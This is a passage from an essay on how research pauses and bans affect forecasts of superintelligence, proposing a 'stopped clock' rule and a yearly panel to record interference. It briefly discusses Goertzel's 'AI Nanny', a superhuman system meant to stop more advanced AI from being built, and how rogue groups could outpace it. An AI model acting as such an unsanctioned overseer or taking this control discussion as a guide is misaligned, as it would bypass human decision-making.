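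The AI Futures Project's forecast was conditional on the industry going as fast as was technically feasible. That condition became false when OpenAI voluntarily paused its training, so the forecast, taken literally, no longer gave any date. It would be more useful to correct the date for the time lost. Two weeks at one company would barely change it, but an extra year or two would change it a great deal, because Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date was only about two years away when he gave it.

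On Spohn's reading, the events of 2026 also changed what counts as normal. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Someone who followed the industry that month might reasonably have disbelieved that leading companies would soon stop training on purpose. By October, she had several examples. If she now makes a forecast hedged with "normally", its date has to allow for pauses of a few weeks, and she cannot use one to excuse a failure, because she expects them.

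### Delay and defeat

Taken literally, Chalmers's definition makes even a two-week pause a defeater, since OpenAI's researchers did not use some of their capacities for those two weeks. If every such pause counted, the hedged claim would have been impossible to refute since August 2026. The claim covers only futures without defeaters, and one would already have occurred, so nothing that happened over the next three centuries could count against it.

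Chalmers cannot have meant this, since a two-week pause is about 0.013 percent of three hundred years, but his definition does not specify how long a stop has to last.

One answer is that a stop is a defeater if it makes the difference between meeting the deadline and missing it. Let T be the deadline, let t be the year in which superintelligence would arrive without any interference, and let c be the total time that interference costs. Superintelligence then arrives in year t + c. The interference makes the difference if t ≤ T but t + c > T, which means that it costs more than T − t years. With a deadline of 300 years, the results are:

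| Arrival without interference | Delay needed to miss the deadline |
|---|---|
| Year 20 | More than 280 years |
| Year 150 | More than 150 years |
| Year 290 | More than 10 years |
| Year 310 | None, since the deadline would have passed anyway |

A ten-year stop is therefore trivial if superintelligence is close but could be decisive if it is far away. Hanson's advice about "soon" applies here too. He thinks it is better to compare one timescale with another, as when a person with cancer needs to know whether the disease will kill her before doctors find a cure. Likewise, a stop is long or short only relative to how much delay a particular claim allows.

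This test is fair in principle, but nobody could use it. Suppose there is still no superintelligence in year 300, and a defender of the claim blames a forty-year ban. Under the test, the ban is a defeater only if superintelligence would have arrived by year 300 without it. That is what we were supposed to learn from the hedged claim, so the defender would have to assume the claim to excuse its failure.

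A forecaster could avoid the problem by not counting time when research is paused. Many legal systems treat the time limit for bringing a lawsuit similarly, and may not count the years when the person with the claim is a child. The hedged claim would then be that superintelligence will arrive within three hundred years of active research. Amodei's year or two would extend the deadline by a year or two, and a forty-year ban would extend it by forty years. Nobody would have to know when superintelligence would have arrived without the delay. A delay would postpone the test of the claim, while a permanent ban or the end of civilization would prevent the test.

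The rule needs refining because a stop can delay progress by more or less time than it lasts. Researchers may keep thinking and chipmakers may keep building during a pause, making progress unusually fast afterwards. A war that destroys chip factories may slow progress for decades after the fighting ends. Most stops are also partial. OpenAI's August pause covered one kind of training at one company, so it should stop the clock for only a small part of the two weeks, perhaps in proportion to OpenAI's share of the world's AI research.

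Chalmers's individual premises are more sensitive to delay than his conclusion. "Soon after" means within decades, so a thirty-year moratorium between AI and AI+ could by itself make the extension premise fail, if the moratorium counted toward that limit. Muehlhauser allowed only two decades for that step, so a two-year pause would use up a tenth of it.

Sometimes nobody can tell a delay from a defeat while it is happening. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, another contributor to the symposium, proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that could watch for and stop attempts to build more advanced AI. As Awret describes it, the Nanny would either prevent a singularity permanently or delay one until humanity understood how to bring it about safely. The two versions could look exactly alike for the first hundred years. The length of OpenAI's September pause is similarly uncertain, because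 its end depends on when the company is confident in its safeguards.

Chalmers doubted that the Nanny would work. It would be harder to build than an ordinary AI system of the same intelligence, so somebody would probably have an ordinary system one level above it by the time it was ready. He thought that a huge worldwide project might avoid this, but that a single rogue group could still break away before the Nanny was complete. If he is right, a ban enforced by machines is more likely to delay superintelligence than to prevent it.

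### Recording interference as it happens

Someone would still have to record when a pause stopped the forecast's clock, ideally before anyone knew the outcome. Companies know most about their own pauses, but they may want to exaggerate them to appear responsible or understate them to reassure investors. Forecasters whose dates have passed have an incentive to blame interference.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey suggests an alternative. "AGI" is at least as vague as "defeater", so the institute named judges in advance and specified that, for the purposes of its question, AGI exists when more than half of the panel agrees that it does. A similar panel could meet every January and estimate how much AI research wars, bans, shortages and pauses had prevented in the past year. Its members would not know whether superintelligence was going to arrive by the deadline, so they could not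 adjust their estimates to protect the claim or refute it. Because no panelist will serve for three centuries, the members would have to choose their successors and put the rules for estimating in writing.

The panel would need evidence from outside the companies. The AI Futures Project has proposed verified disclosures of how companies allocate their computing power, as a step toward pacing the industry. These disclosures would also let the panel see how many chips a company had moved away from training, and for how many weeks.

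They would not settle every case. If a company moved its chips from training to serving customers because customers paid better, the panel would have to decide whether that was interference or ordinary business. If the company moved them because its last three training runs had brought almost no improvement, the panel should leave the clock running, since this would be evidence of diminishing returns. The panel would need to see the results of the runs as well as the number of chips.
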